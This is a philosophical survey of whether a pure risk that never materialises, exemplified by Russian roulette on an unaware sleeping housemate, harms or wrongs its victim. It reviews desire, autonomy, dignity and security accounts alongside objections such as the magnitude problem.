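# Is a Sleeping Person Harmed or Wronged by a Gun That Does Not Fire?

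## The case of the sleeping victim and what it is meant to test

The ethics of risk is the part of moral philosophy that deals with acts that might hurt people, whether or not they do, such as drunk driving or releasing a toxic chemical into a river. Most such acts are easy to see as a moral concern because some of them end in injury and people who know about the danger worry. This is harder to explain for a pure risk, which never turns into the threatened harm and which the exposed person never learns of. Yet most people still feel, in some cases strongly, that the exposed person has something to complain about.

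The usual test case is a game of Russian roulette. In Bowen's (2022) version, from *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, a woman is asleep when her housemate comes into the room, points a gun at her and pulls the trigger. By luck, no bullet comes out. The housemate is satisfied with one round and never plays again. Bowen calls the two women Target and Shooter, but this report calls them "the sleeper" and "the shooter" because those names are easier to keep apart.

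Each detail of the case removes a possible source of harm. The empty chamber rules out injury and death, which would settle the matter at once. Sleep rules out terror, and secrecy rules out whatever would follow if the sleeper found out. Bowen imagines the shooter explaining herself the next morning. The sleeper might then be distressed, buy a lock, spend time at friends' houses or move out. Those would be real harms, but they lie "downstream" of the trigger pull and need never happen, so he sets them aside. The last detail, that the shooter never plays again, rules out future danger. A housemate who played every night would have about an 84 percent chance of killing the sleeper within ten nights, and we could then say that the sleeper's life was in a bad way without considering any particular pull of the trigger. This leaves a single exposure to a one-in-six chance of death, which left no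 trace in the sleeper's body, mind or prospects.

Other versions of the case suggest that readers are not reacting mainly to the shooter's intrusion into a sleeping person's bedroom. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, begins with a drunk driver, Beth, who swerves on her way home and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Rowe thinks that Beth wrongs Adam on a number of plausible accounts, even though she never enters his home. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, keeps the revolver but leaves out the housemate and the bedroom. He describes the victim only as "asleep or otherwise unaware", and he expects the same reaction.

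### Pure and impure risk

The word "pure" comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson's essay "Imposing Risks", written for Gibson's *To breathe freely* (1985). Most philosophers cite the essay from her 1986 book *Rights, Restitution, and Risk*. Thomson described an agent who repeatedly imposes a risk of some unwanted outcome but may never cause it, which is pure risk imposition. The imposition is impure if the outcome occurs, as in her example of turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death.

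A victim who escapes the bullet may still learn of the danger and be frightened. Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, points out that Thomson's description matches his own only if "unwanted outcome" covers fear and disruption as well as injury. Rowe likewise treats a risk as impure once the victim's awareness of it causes fear or anxiety. The sleeper must therefore never learn of the risk. Few real cases are sure to meet this demanding condition, but without it nobody could tell whether the objection was to the risk or to the fright.

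### What the intuition might be tracking

Hardly anyone thinks the shooter did nothing objectionable. The disagreement is over what kind of objection it is.

One answer is that she harmed the sleeper. On this view, exposure to a risk is itself a harm, whatever happens afterwards. This "risk harm" is separate from the "outcome harm", which here would be the sleeper's death. Claire Finkelstein, Oberdiek and Adriana Placani have each defended a version of this view, Finkelstein by appeal to preferences, Oberdiek to autonomy and Placani to dignity.

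Another possibility is that she wronged the sleeper without harming her. To wrong someone is to breach a duty owed to that person, which gives them a complaint. Philosophers spell this out in different ways. On one definition that Rowe cites, a person wrongs another when their indefensible conduct violates the other's right. On a second, they wrong another when they fail to treat the other as someone to whom they owe a justification. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, has an example of harm without a wrong. A billionaire loses a thousand dollars by accident, which Rabenberg thinks harms him slightly. If a thief takes the money instead, the harm is the same, but the billionaire also has a complaint against the thief. The sleeper may have been wronged without being harmed, as may the owner of a house that a trespasser secretly uses and leaves spotless.

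A person can also act wrongly without wronging anyone. A man who burns the last copy of a great poem, which belongs to no one, has arguably acted wrongly, but it is hard to name anyone who could demand an apology. Perhaps the shooter is like him. Bowen notes that, on the evidence the shooter had, there was a one-in-six chance of killing someone and nothing to gain, which is a very good reason not to pull the trigger. But that reason alone does not give the sleeper any special standing to complain. Thomson, who supplied the vocabulary, came to deny that people have a right against risk of harm as such, though Bowen reports that Thomson saw the appeal of such a right.

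Last, the intuition about the roulette case may concern only the shooter's character and have little to do with the sleeper. Someone who gambles with a housemate's life for amusement is reckless and callous, whether or not she harms or wrongs anyone. Similarly, a surgeon who performs the right operation out of contempt for the patient shows a fault in her character, even though she does what she ought to do.

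These answers are compatible, since a person can be both harmed and wronged, and everyone can agree that the shooter is callous. The dispute is over which answer explains why the risk matters morally. Here Bowen separates the question of whether risk is ever harmful in itself from the question of whether its being harmful is what makes it matter morally. Someone could answer yes to the first and no to the second if risk harmed only a few of the people whom it is wrong to expose to it.

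Smith thinks the sleeper's complaint is real, and offers some signs of it. No amount of pleasure for the shooter or anyone else would justify the game. The victim or a bystander may use force, even extreme force, to prevent it. And without a strong reason or excuse, the shooter would deserve punishment, perhaps severe. Smith treats these as defeasible evidence that the act infringes a right. The permission to use force on the victim's behalf is better evidence than the punishment, because it seems to come from something that she in particular can insist on. Punishment would be nearly as fitting if the act were wrong but infringed no right, since a society might punish recklessness to discourage it.

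Most people, if asked why the shooter should not have done it, would say that she could have killed the sleeper. Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, takes that answer seriously. She complains that much of the literature explains the wrong by a special feature of risking, such as a frustrated preference, a lost option or a form of domination, without mentioning the wrongness of killing. She also observes that, other things equal, the worse an act is, the worse it is to risk it. Any of the answers above can fairly be expected to account for this connection. But the killing never took place, so it is an odd thing for the sleeper to complain of.

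### What depends on the answer

The most practical issue is compensation. Many people believe that a wrongdoer owes compensation only to those she has harmed, and Rowe points out that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, requires a foreseeable loss or harm. If risk is itself a harm, far more conduct calls for compensation than most people now suppose, including drunk driving that injures no one. David McCarthy has argued that people could owe compensation for a risk even where it did no harm.

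The shooter owes the sleeper an apology if she wronged him, whether or not she also harmed him. If she acted wrongly but did not wrong him in particular, he has no more claim to an apology than a neighbour who hears the story and is appalled. She is blameworthy on any of these views, because she was callous.

Defensive force poses a serious problem for the view that exposure to risk is no harm. Most theories permit force only in proportion to the harm it averts. Suppose a third housemate sees the gun and could stop the shooter by breaking her arm, but the chamber is in fact empty. If exposure to risk is no harm, there is no averted harm to weigh against the broken arm. Bowen draws out an awkward implication. Unless the shooter has made herself liable to such force, she keeps her right against it. Since people may usually defend themselves when others violate their rights, she might be entitled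 to fight off the rescuer. Bowen does not think the problem is insoluble, but he thinks it would be simpler if risk were harmful.

The same goes for two further puzzles he raises. John Stuart Mill held that the law may restrict only conduct that would have harmed others, which raises the question of what the law is protecting the sleeper from. And many theories tie the strength of a right to how bad it would be for the holder if someone ignored it, which is why a right against torture is stronger than a right against a slap. Yet the sleeper's right seems very strong, even though ignoring it left her no worse off in any way she could point to.

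The case also matters to philosophers who hold that an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone. If the shooter's act was not bad for the sleeper, they must either find someone else it was bad for or give up the claim that it was bad.

### Harm and wellbeing

The debate draws on two accounts of harm. On the counterfactual account, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, calls this the more traditional view, and Bowen adopts it. The account is morally neutral, so a person who justifiably fights off an attacker still harms the attacker. Being hit by a falling tree is also the same harm whether the wind or another person made it fall. To apply the account to the sleeper, we compare her life as it went with her life as it would have gone had the shooter never left her own room. The two are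 identical in every respect the sleeper could notice.

Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, held instead that a harm is a setback to a person's legitimate interests. He distinguished welfare interests, the things people need in order to pursue any goals at all, such as physical health and freedom from coercion, from ulterior interests, which lie in the goals themselves, such as professional achievement or political power. He granted that an earthquake can cause enormous harm in the ordinary sense, but held that harm in the usual legal sense requires a human being to invade someone's interests. Rowe says that Finkelstein, Oberdiek and Placani all work with this setback account. It suits them because the shooter did not set back her victim's health, but she may have set back an interest in not running unwanted risks or in having one's dignity respected.

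Zhou defends another account, on which an event harms a person if it causes them to be worse off than they were before. This account does not obviously imply that the sleeper was harmed, since she wakes up just as she went to bed. But being asleep does not rule out harm. Rabenberg imagines breaking an unconscious person's arm and then restoring it to its original state, and he counts the break as a harm even though the victim never felt it. His victim did have a broken arm, however, and whether anything comparable happened to the sleeper depends on what "worse off" means. Neither a counterfactual comparison nor a historical one can settle that.

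Hedonism rules out harm to the sleeping victim, while desire theories and objective-list theories leave the question open. For a hedonist, wellbeing consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain, so something that never affects a person's experience cannot be bad for her, and pure risk is harmless by definition. On a desire theory, her life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, and a desire can fail without her knowing it. A man who wants a faithful wife does not get what he wants if she is secretly unfaithful. A sleeping person still has desires on Bowen's account, which counts those she would report if asked. An objective-list theorist holds that certain things, usually including friendship, knowledge and health, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. On such a view secret betrayal can make a life worse, and Thomas Nagel, whom Rowe quotes, thought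 that much of a person's life takes place outside "the boundaries of his body and his mind". Whether being shot at with an empty chamber also makes a life worse depends on what is on the list.

### Two ways to say "one in six"

In most of this literature, "risk" means the probability of a harm. That probability can be a fact about the world or about what someone has reason to think.

An objective chance depends on the world, not on what anyone believes. It is often understood as a frequency. If a fair coin is tossed many times, the share of tails settles towards a half, so the chance of tails on any one toss is a half. An evidence-relative probability depends on the evidence available to the agent, which may not support her opinion. A shooter who had convinced herself, against her own evidence, that the gun was empty would be wrong to put the risk at zero. Oberdiek ties the evidence-relative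 view to the reasonable person of negligence law, who has to take care in finding out the relevant facts but need not know everything. A review of his later book in the online law journal Jotwell places the view between judging risk by whatever the agent believes, which is too lenient on careless people, and judging it by all the actual facts, which is too demanding.

Before the shooter spins the cylinder, the objective chance that the gun will fire and the evidence-relative probability are both one in six. Once the cylinder stops, the two seem to differ. The bullet is already either under the hammer or not, but the shooter cannot see which and still has every reason to say one in six. Similarly, a coin that has landed under a cup is already heads or tails, but anyone who has not looked should still say the probability of heads is a half.

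## Russian roulette on a sleeping housemate: is she harmed?

Anyone who thinks the shooter harmed the sleeper has to name something the sleeper lost. Philosophers have proposed four main candidates: the satisfaction of a desire, a safe option, her dignity and her security.

Risk matters when someone is deciding what to do. If the only difference between two policies is that one gives somebody a higher chance of dying early, that is normally reason enough to choose the other. In *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, Adler (2025) separates this from the harder question of whether risk also affects how well a whole life goes. If risk is a harm in itself, the sleeper's life went worse for her than an otherwise identical life without the trigger pull.

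Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, distinguishes two views on which imposing risk is wrong because it is harmful. On the Constitutive Claim, being at risk is itself a loss of wellbeing, for example because it frustrates a preference or sets back an interest in autonomy. On the Contingent Claim, risk harms people through its effects, such as psychological distress. She thinks that the Constitutive Claim fails and that the Contingent Claim holds only in a narrow range of cases. The roulette case lies outside that range because the sleeper never finds out. If the shooter harmed her at all, the exposure to risk must itself be the harm.

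### A frustrated desire

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, defended the claim that risk harm exists, which she called the Risk Harm Thesis. In one of her examples, quoted by Adler, an airline neglects its planes and an engine quits in midair, but a passenger learns of the failure only after getting off. Finkelstein finds it plausible that the flight harmed this passenger, who was worse off than people on sound planes. The example isolates risk less well than the roulette case because the passenger does find out, and some readers may be responding to the fright that follows, though Finkelstein's claim does not depend on it.

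Finkelstein co-wrote the introduction to the law review symposium in which her article appeared. That introduction, *Preferences and Rational Choice* (Adler, Finkelstein and Huang 2003), restates the thesis that risk is itself a harm in economic terms, calling being at risk an "intrinsically dispreferable feature of outcomes". This departs from the standard economic model, on which people's preferences depend only on the outcomes they can expect. Finkelstein also holds that a chance of a benefit is itself a benefit, even to someone who ends up with nothing, so a losing lottery ticket still benefits its holder.

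A desire theory of wellbeing supports the claim that the shooter harmed the sleeper. The sleeper does not want people to play Russian roulette on her, so the shooter frustrated one of her desires. That makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been, which counts as harm on the counterfactual account. Bowen notes that the argument does not need the full desire theory, only the claim that frustrated desires are one of the things that make a life go worse.

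Critics have asked which desires count. Stephen Perry, a legal philosopher, objects to counting the desires people actually have, since people can prefer almost anything, including danger, and so nothing guarantees that risk harms them. Oberdiek objects that people often want what is bad for them. Bowen illustrates this with a man who wants a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. If the desires that count are instead the ones a person would have if they knew the facts, Oberdiek argues, risk disappears. A fully informed sleeper would know that the chamber under the hammer was empty, so she would have nothing to object to. If it had been loaded, she would have objected to being shot rather than to being put at risk.

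Bowen thinks Finkelstein can answer both objections. If wellbeing depends on a person's own attitudes, we should expect risk to harm only the people who mind it, and many philosophers accept this kind of theory because it ties wellbeing to attitudes. Getting the pie may be good for the man in one respect, though it is bad for him overall because the allergic reaction frustrates so many of his other desires. Bowen adds that someone who ate the pie without wanting it and had the same reaction would seem to fare slightly worse than the man does.

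Bowen distinguishes the full information a person could have before an event from the full information they could have after it. Suppose the allergy causes a reaction only half the time. A man who learns this before he eats still has a risk to worry about. Only someone who also knows how the meal turned out can say there was nothing to fear.

This works better for the pie than for the gun. Whether the man's allergy will flare up may still be open when he picks up his fork, but the bullet's position is settled once the cylinder stops. A sleeper who knew every fact that held before the trigger pull would know that she was safe. Bowen recognizes the general problem that, if determinism is true, anyone who knew all the earlier facts could work out the later ones. He suggests counting the desires of someone who is *reasonably* informed, a view Oberdiek had already allowed might be possible. But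 its defender must explain why we should imagine the sleeper knowing about the revolver and not the bullet's position. The obvious explanation is that nobody in the room knew where the bullet was, which oddly makes the sleeper's wellbeing depend on other people's ignorance.

Bowen's own objection concerns why people want to avoid risk. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Chris Heathwood, Dan wants it to snow in the mountains so that he can ski. It snows, but he never gets to ski. The snow seems to have done him no good, because his desire for it was derivative, meaning he wanted it only for the sake of something else. Bowen adds a case about an apple. In one world, a man can reach the last apple on a tree. In another, the apple hangs higher, so he also wants a ladder, and there is one nearby. If satisfying derivative desires made a life better, we would have to accept the implausible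 conclusion that his life goes better in the world with the higher apple, because he gets two things he wanted instead of one.

So it seems that only desires for things we want for their own sake count towards wellbeing. Bowen thinks the desire not to be at risk isn't one of these, since people want to avoid risks of harm because they want to avoid harm. Dan got the snow he wanted but not the skiing he wanted it for, whereas the sleeper avoided harm even though she was put at risk. To make the cases match, suppose that no snow falls but the resort makes its own, and Dan skis all day. It would be strange to say that his day went slightly worse because no snow fell.

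Bowen thinks that ordinary desires to avoid risk depend on the desire to avoid harm, though some people will say that they hate being at risk for its own sake. In reply, he imagines Bloggs, who does not care whether she suffers a certain harm because she would be fully compensated for it, and for any anxiety or aversion to gambling. Yet she still wants not to be at risk of this harm. Bowen finds this desire very odd, and he takes its oddness as evidence for his view.

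The example is weaker where the harm is death, since nobody can compensate the sleeper for that. Bloggs might also have an ordinary reason to object. If her housemate rolled dice to decide whether to break her leg, she could resent having her leg treated as a stake in a game, however good the payout. But that objection rests on a desire about how other people behave towards her, which gives her no reason to mind risk as such.

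Bowen also has a fallback argument in case some people do want to avoid risk for its own sake. The shooter would then harm a sleeper who has that desire but not one who merely wants to stay alive. Playing roulette on either sleeper seems wrong, so harm cannot be what makes it wrong.

Zhou (2024) has since defended the desire account in *Undesirably risky affairs*, while conceding that it is "widely unpopular". Zhou responds to the objection that risk harm does not exist, which Zhou considers perhaps the most formidable, and to the objection that accepting risk harm would have unwelcome results. A Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Harm and risks of harm* (2022), combines the same kind of account with a comparison of the victim's life before and after the event. On this view, an unwanted risk can harm the sleeper because her life now contains a frustrated desire that it did not contain the previous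 evening.

Zhou claims that people exposed to unwanted risks *can* suffer harm, and Bowen's fallback position is compatible with that. To establish a stronger claim, Zhou would need to show that nearly everyone wants to avoid risk for its own sake, and the example of Dan makes that doubtful.

### A safe option

Oberdiek's account does not depend on what the sleeper wants. He observes that people can lose options without noticing. If someone sets a trap on a path and nobody steps there, the trap does not injure or upset anyone. But stepping on that spot is no longer an acceptable option, and enough traps would leave people with no safe way to go. Oberdiek draws on Joseph Raz's view that a person is autonomous only if they have an adequate range of valuable options. If autonomy is part of wellbeing, taking away options can harm a person who never misses them.

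Bowen models the idea with two doors, each leading to something worthwhile. Someone secretly locks door B, and the person choosing, without knowing this, walks through door A. On Raz's view, her choice was less autonomous than she believed, because B was never available.

Not everyone accepts this picture of autonomy. The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti holds that a choice is involuntary if it was made because there was no acceptable alternative. Bowen builds on this a view of autonomy in which the woman who picked door A chose freely, since the locked door played no part in her reasons. Ben Colburn suggested to Bowen another difficulty for Oberdiek's view, which is that a person with plenty of good options can lose one and still have an adequate range. A defender of Oberdiek can reply that every lost option reduces autonomy a little. But that makes the harm very small for most people,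 which fits badly with the feeling that the shooter did something serious.

Oberdiek applies the idea to a bullet that flies just past the head of a person who never notices. One step to the left would have killed him, so he had far less freedom to move about safely than he thought. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, finds this "a bit odd" as an account of what was wrong. The victim of an attempted murder would complain that someone tried to kill him, and hardly that he lost the option of stepping left, though he might well mention that the step would have killed him.

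A sharper example, from an exchange in Jotwell about Oberdiek's article, shows that the number of options a threat removes is a poor guide to how serious it is. Suppose you are sitting in a chair, and a gunman either aims at the chair, so that you will die if you stay still, or rigs up a device that will kill you if you move at all. The device removes every option except sitting still, while the gun removes only that one. But the gun is clearly worse if you mean to sit there for a while and the gunman means to shoot.

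The sleeper poses a further problem because she is not choosing anything. Bowen asks which valuable option the shooter took from her. He allows that the shooter may have made her earlier choice to go to bed less than autonomous. A bullet would also have ended all her later choices, but the shooter only risked that. To show that her later choices are unaffected, Bowen adds a second pair of doors behind door A. The locked door undermined the woman's first choice, but she can choose between the new doors as freely as anyone. If she could not, one secret interference would undermine every choice she made for the rest of her life. Likewise, the sleeper's decisions at breakfast are as much her own as they would have been on any other morning.

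Oberdiek's view suits lasting dangers better than momentary ones. A family living beside an unmarked minefield has fewer safe places to walk, whether or not they know it. A trigger pull is over in an instant, and the sleeper could not have got out of bed during it.

Infants are a more serious difficulty for Oberdiek's account. A baby has no autonomy, so nobody can take away the options it needs to be autonomous. Killing a baby would deprive it of the chance of an autonomous life, but if the gun does not fire, it keeps that chance. On this account, a game of roulette might harm a mother but could not harm the baby asleep beside her. Bowen finds this implausible, and he makes the same point about people in the late stages of Alzheimer's disease and about his dog. He thinks similar objections apply to Maria Paola Ferretti's view that the problem with risk is a loss of overall freedom. Placani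 adds the case of someone who fires at a person in a coma. The victim's freedom of movement is not reduced, yet the act seems just as bad.

### Dignity

Placani's own explanation is that some risks harm people by denying their standing as equals. She argues that a person's relationship to the people around her is as much a part of her life as her body or her wealth, so an act that damages it can harm her. She counts dignity among Feinberg's welfare interests and thinks it depends on how people treat one another. Some philosophers think that human beings have dignity by nature and cannot lose it, but Placani replies that dignity would then need no protection. The victim does not have to notice how she is treated, so Placani can say that the gunman harms the person in a coma.

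The shooter's motive decides whether this account covers the roulette case. Placani confines her main argument to people who raise the odds of harm *in order to* cause it. She contrasts them with Martin, who puts obstacles on the course of a drag race to make it more exciting. Martin intends the danger, but he would be devastated if anyone got hurt. The shooter seems to be more like Martin, since she plays for amusement and, as Bowen describes the case, may be relieved when the gun does not fire. Placani says that reckless and even negligent risks can damage dignity too, but she does not try to say which ones do. Her view could easily be extended to the shooter, because playing Russian roulette on a housemate plainly treats her as though she does not count for much, but Placani does not give the argument that this extension needs.

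Placani's view also faces a circularity objection from the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd. Hurd argues that to risk is to risk a wrong, so the wrong cannot consist in the risking. If it did, any account of what the shooter risked would have to mention risking again, without end. Her argument would apply equally to harm. Placani answers that two different harms are involved. The shooter immediately inflicts the harm of being a target by risking a second harm, the injury that the act may cause. This answer seems sufficient, since the insult of being made a target differs from a gunshot wound.

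Bowen sees another circularity, this time in the explanation. Playing roulette on someone is presumably disrespectful because we owe people a duty not to expose them to such risks, so the disrespect cannot also explain that duty. Placani invites this objection when she writes that nobody can violate another's dignity without acting wrongfully.

*Risky Killing* (Lazar 2017) may offer a way out. Lazar imagines Allie, a demolition worker who blows up a building although there is a 0.8 probability that someone is inside. Let *B* be the profit from the demolition and *V* the value of not killing an innocent person. Allie is sure to get *B* and accepts a 0.8 chance of losing *V*, so she acts as if *B* were at least 0.8*V*. This means that she values not killing someone at no more than 1.25 times the profit. If the probability were only 0.01, she could value it at up to 100 times the profit, which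 is still low but much less insulting.

The same calculation applies to the shooter. She is sure of her amusement and accepts a one-in-six chance of killing her housemate, so she acts as if the sleeper's life were worth at most six times the fun of one round. We need only believe that the sleeper's life matters a great deal to see why this is insulting. The explanation requires no separate duty about risk, so it can avoid Bowen's circle. But the calculation shows how little the shooter values the sleeper, and valuing someone too little need not make that person's life go any worse. Lazar himself uses the calculation to argue instead that riskier killings are more serious wrongs than less risky ones.

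Bowen also objects that Placani's view makes risk harm peculiar, because whether it occurs depends on whether the risk was justified. A person who shoots an attacker in justified self-defence shows him no disrespect, so on Placani's account putting him at risk does him no harm, even though the bullet harms him if it hits. Adler takes a middle position. He denies that a risk in the frequency sense makes a life go worse, but allows that a risk judged by another person's evidence may be a harm to dignity.

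### Security

The last candidate is security. Lazar borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that some goods depend on what would happen in other circumstances. A friend who would drop you if you lost your money is not a true friend, even if you stay rich all your life. Lazar thinks security works the same way, so a secure person avoids wrongful harm and would still have avoided it if her luck had been worse. The sleeper survived only because the bullet happened to be in another chamber.

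Lazar gives two reasons why security is good in itself, apart from the peace of mind it brings. The first is that the more a person depends on luck, the less control she has over her life, and so the less autonomous she is. This reason is vulnerable to the objections to Oberdiek, since a baby has no control to lose. The second is that a person is better off if those around her are disposed not to threaten her, and to help her if someone else does, even if she never needs the help.

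Bowen does not see how other people's dispositions could affect a person's wellbeing unless she has a valuable relationship with them. That exception may well cover the sleeper, who believes that she shares a home with someone who would not shoot her. But if the housemate's disposition is the problem, the trigger pull adds very little. If the phone had rung and the housemate had put down the gun to answer it, the sleeper would still be living with someone just as ready to gamble with her life. Lazar writes that risky killings undermine security by "exposing" a disposition to harm, and what an act exposes must have been there already. On the counterfactual account, then, the trigger pull did not deprive the sleeper of a well-disposed housemate, because she never had one.

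Bowen agrees with Lazar that it matters morally whether people could easily have been hurt. He denies only that safety is part of wellbeing. One of his reasons is that the safety in question is the safety of a person's wellbeing, so counting it as part of wellbeing would make the definition circular. Lazar could probably avoid the circularity by listing the things that have to be safe, such as life and health, and leaving safety off the list.

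Stephen John thinks risk harms people because it undermines their ability to form reasonable plans. Jonathan Herington replies that a person needs only to *believe* she is free from risk to enjoy the good of planning, and Bowen agrees. The sleeper believed she was safe both when she went to bed and when she woke up. If she had planned to meet a friend for lunch, she could still go. John might answer that a plan made in ignorance of the revolver is not reasonable, even if it works out. But it is hard to say what good she lost if she had no reason to suspect anything and still met her friend.

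### An infant and a person who does not mind

Bowen uses victims other than the sleeper to test whether an account of the harm could also explain the wrong. It would be wrong to play the game on a baby, and presumably also on an adult who is indifferent to risk but has not agreed to it. If an account implies that the game does not harm these people, its defenders must explain the wrong in some other way. Asking what the baby would want if it understood the situation is of doubtful help, because a baby that could understand it would be very unlike a real one.

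The dignity view handles these cases comparatively well. Placani sets aside risks to which the victim has consented, but a person who is merely indifferent to danger has not consented to it and can still be the target of contempt. Babies are a harder case because Placani usually writes about the dignity of moral agents, which babies are not. But she also appeals to the inherent worth of human beings and includes the person in a coma, so she presumably includes babies too. Lazar's point about other people's goodwill applies to babies more easily, since they depend on it for everything.

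Pitari (2025) argues in *Can a Risk Be a Harm, and When Is Imposing Risk Wrong?* that pure risk cannot itself be a harm, and explores whether an act's wrongness might depend entirely on the unjustifiable risks it creates, whether or not it hurts anyone. On this view, the baby and the indifferent adult would need no special treatment.

The table shows whether the game harms the victim under each proposal, assuming the gun does not fire and nobody ever finds out.

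| Proposed loss | Sleeping adult | Infant | Adult indifferent to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction of a desire | Only if she wants to avoid risk for its own sake | No | No |
| A safe option | Doubtful, as she is not choosing anything | No | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Dignity | Yes, if reckless risks count | Probably, if a person in a coma counts | Yes, unless she consented |
| Security as control over one's life | Yes, as she depended on luck | No | Yes |
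| Security as other people's goodwill | Yes, if attitudes alone can affect wellbeing | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Ability to plan | No, as she still believes she is safe | No | No |

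## Lightning and a hidden heart condition: the same risk with no one imposing it

*How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* (Stefánsson 2024) describes a woman whose heart condition could kill her under enough stress. She never comes under that much stress, and she lives out her life without having symptoms or learning of the condition. Like the sleeper, she faces a pure risk and depends on luck to survive, but nobody imposed the risk on her. If being at risk is itself a harm, she is harmed, perhaps for decades.

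Stefánsson thinks her risk of a heart attack may well have harmed her. He uses Feinberg's account of harm as a setback to a person's interests, and compares her risk to the temperature outside. On the theory of probability he adopts, facts independent of anyone's beliefs determine the risk, just as they determine the temperature. If a hot day makes it unsafe for her to go running, the heat may set back her interests. A high risk of a heart attack could likewise set back her interest in safety, even if she does not know about it.

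The comparison helps explain how a risk could affect someone who is unaware of it, but it leaves open whether she has an interest in safety for its own sake. If she runs in the heat and comes home well, whether the heat harmed her is as disputable as whether the heart condition did. Stephen Perry, whose view Placani discusses, thinks that harm requires a setback to a core interest, such as life, health, dignity or freedom of movement. He thinks the interest in not being at risk of injury derives from the interest in not being injured, so a setback to it is not a harm. Placani objects that he assumes what he needs to prove. She argues that some risks set back dignity, which Perry counts as a core interest. That argument does not apply to the heart condition, because nobody has treated the woman with disrespect, so Stefánsson needs safety itself to be a core interest.

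### The same odds without the shooter

The heart condition is an imperfect match for the roulette case. It lasts a lifetime rather than an instant, Stefánsson gives no odds, and some people will count a defective heart as poor health whether or not it is dangerous. We can get closer by adapting Bowen's example of a falling tree. One night, a storm gives the tree outside the sleeper's window a one-in-six chance of coming through the roof and killing her. The tree holds, the landlord happens to fell it for firewood the next day, and she never learns that she was in danger.

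Most people would probably say that she was lucky, and few would say that the storm harmed her. But if the tree had broken her leg, it would plainly have harmed her, even though nobody was to blame. So if risk were a harm in the way that a broken leg is, people should still feel that she was harmed when there is no shooter. That feeling seems to fade, which suggests that they were reacting to something about the shooter's conduct.

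A defender can say that the storm did harm her, but that we overlook this because she has no grievance against anyone. The philosopher Charlotte Unruh discusses a pill that raises a man's wellbeing for a while. She thinks he is harmed when it wears off, but that this harm is normal and expected and does not wrong him, which arguably limits its moral significance. The harm from the storm may be similar. But the sleeper was as likely to be killed by the tree as by the gun, so any harm that consists only in being at risk should be the same in both cases and cannot explain why the game of roulette seems so much worse.

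The difference is easier to explain if the complaint is about conduct. Yehuda Adar and Ronen Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, treat an unreasonable risk as a wrong whether or not it causes harm, and a storm cannot be unreasonable. Bowen borrows an image from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who contrasts a ball resting in a hollow with one perched on the point of a cone. Neither falls, but the ball on the cone easily could have. The sleeper was like the ball on the cone both under the tree and in front of the gun. Nobody has a right against a tree, but Bowen suggests that the sleeper may have a right that other people not put her in such a position.

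### Limiting the claim to risks that people impose

Nature can cause most of the losses that philosophers have proposed. The woman with the bad heart presumably wants a sound one, so Zhou's claim about "unwanted risks" could cover her. Oberdiek's account of lost options fits her better than it fits the sleeper, since for years sprinting for a bus could have killed her, much as stepping onto a hidden trap would. She also had little control over whether she survived. Dignity is different, because a heart condition cannot show contempt. It also cannot bear anyone goodwill or ill will, which was Lazar's other concern.

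A defender might therefore say that only imposed risks are harms. Rowe states the thesis he attacks as a claim about the "imposition" of a risk, and he considers only risks for which somebody is culpable. Placani's main argument is narrower still, covering only risks imposed intentionally and without consent. She begins with these partly because she wants to show that at least some risks are harms, and these seem the most promising cases, since both the act and the agent's state of mind are closely connected to harm.

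Bowen objects that this leaves a strange asymmetry. A falling tree can harm someone whether the wind or a person brings it down, but on Placani's view the *risk* of its falling is harmful only when a person is responsible for it.

Placani could fairly answer that some harms can only be inflicted by a person. The weather cannot betray or slander anyone, and being made a target is more like being slandered than like breaking a leg. In one of her examples, a daughter aims a gun at her mother from a distance, but a car blocks her view and stops her from shooting. Placani thinks the mother is already worse off, because her daughter has made her a target. But then the daughter's treatment of her is the harm, and the danger matters only as part of that treatment. Someone who began by claiming that it is bad for people to be in danger would now be defending a different claim.

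### The magnitude problem

Bowen has an objection that applies however a defender explains the harm. He begins by noting that we ordinarily talk about a risk of harm, not a risk of *more* harm, which would be odd if the risk already harmed people. Placani is willing to revise the phrase, and sometimes writes about the likelihood that "(more) harm" will follow. But the extra harm then has to be counted in the total.

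Suppose someone exposes two people to a risk of electrocution, with a probability of 0.5 for the high-risk victim and 0.25 for the low-risk victim. The shock would be equally bad for both, and Bowen gives it a value of 100. He measures risk harm crudely, by multiplying the probability by the outcome harm, which gives 50 for the high-risk victim and 25 for the low-risk victim. If neither gets a shock, anyone who believes in risk harm should find this ranking reasonable. If both get the shock, adding the risk harm to the outcome harm gives totals of 150 and 125. But both people suffered the same electrocution, and it seems wrong to say that one suffered more harm.

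The result looks even stranger with lightning. If lightning strikes two men and leaves them with the same burns, it would be bizarre to say that it harmed one of them more because he had been standing in a more exposed spot, where a strike was more likely.

Bowen mentions another version, in which someone who suffers a smaller injury after a large risk is harmed just as much overall as someone who suffers a larger injury after a small risk. On his crude measure, for example, an injury of 75 after a 0.6 risk comes to 120, and so does an injury of 100 after a 0.2 risk. Bowen thinks Lazar faces the same problem if security is part of wellbeing.

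Bowen thinks that, "all things considered", the high-risk victim suffered no more harm than the other electrocuted victim. He asks about harm overall in case people who call the two equal are thinking only of the shock. The difference isn't just too small to notice either, since we would readily agree that a victim who had also lost a glove had lost slightly more. Finkelstein and Placani believe in risk harm, yet they share Bowen's intuition about cases like this. Placani remarks that "a broken limb is a broken limb after all". She also worries that a broken limb might come at the end of an infinite series of increasing risks, each of which would add to the total harm.

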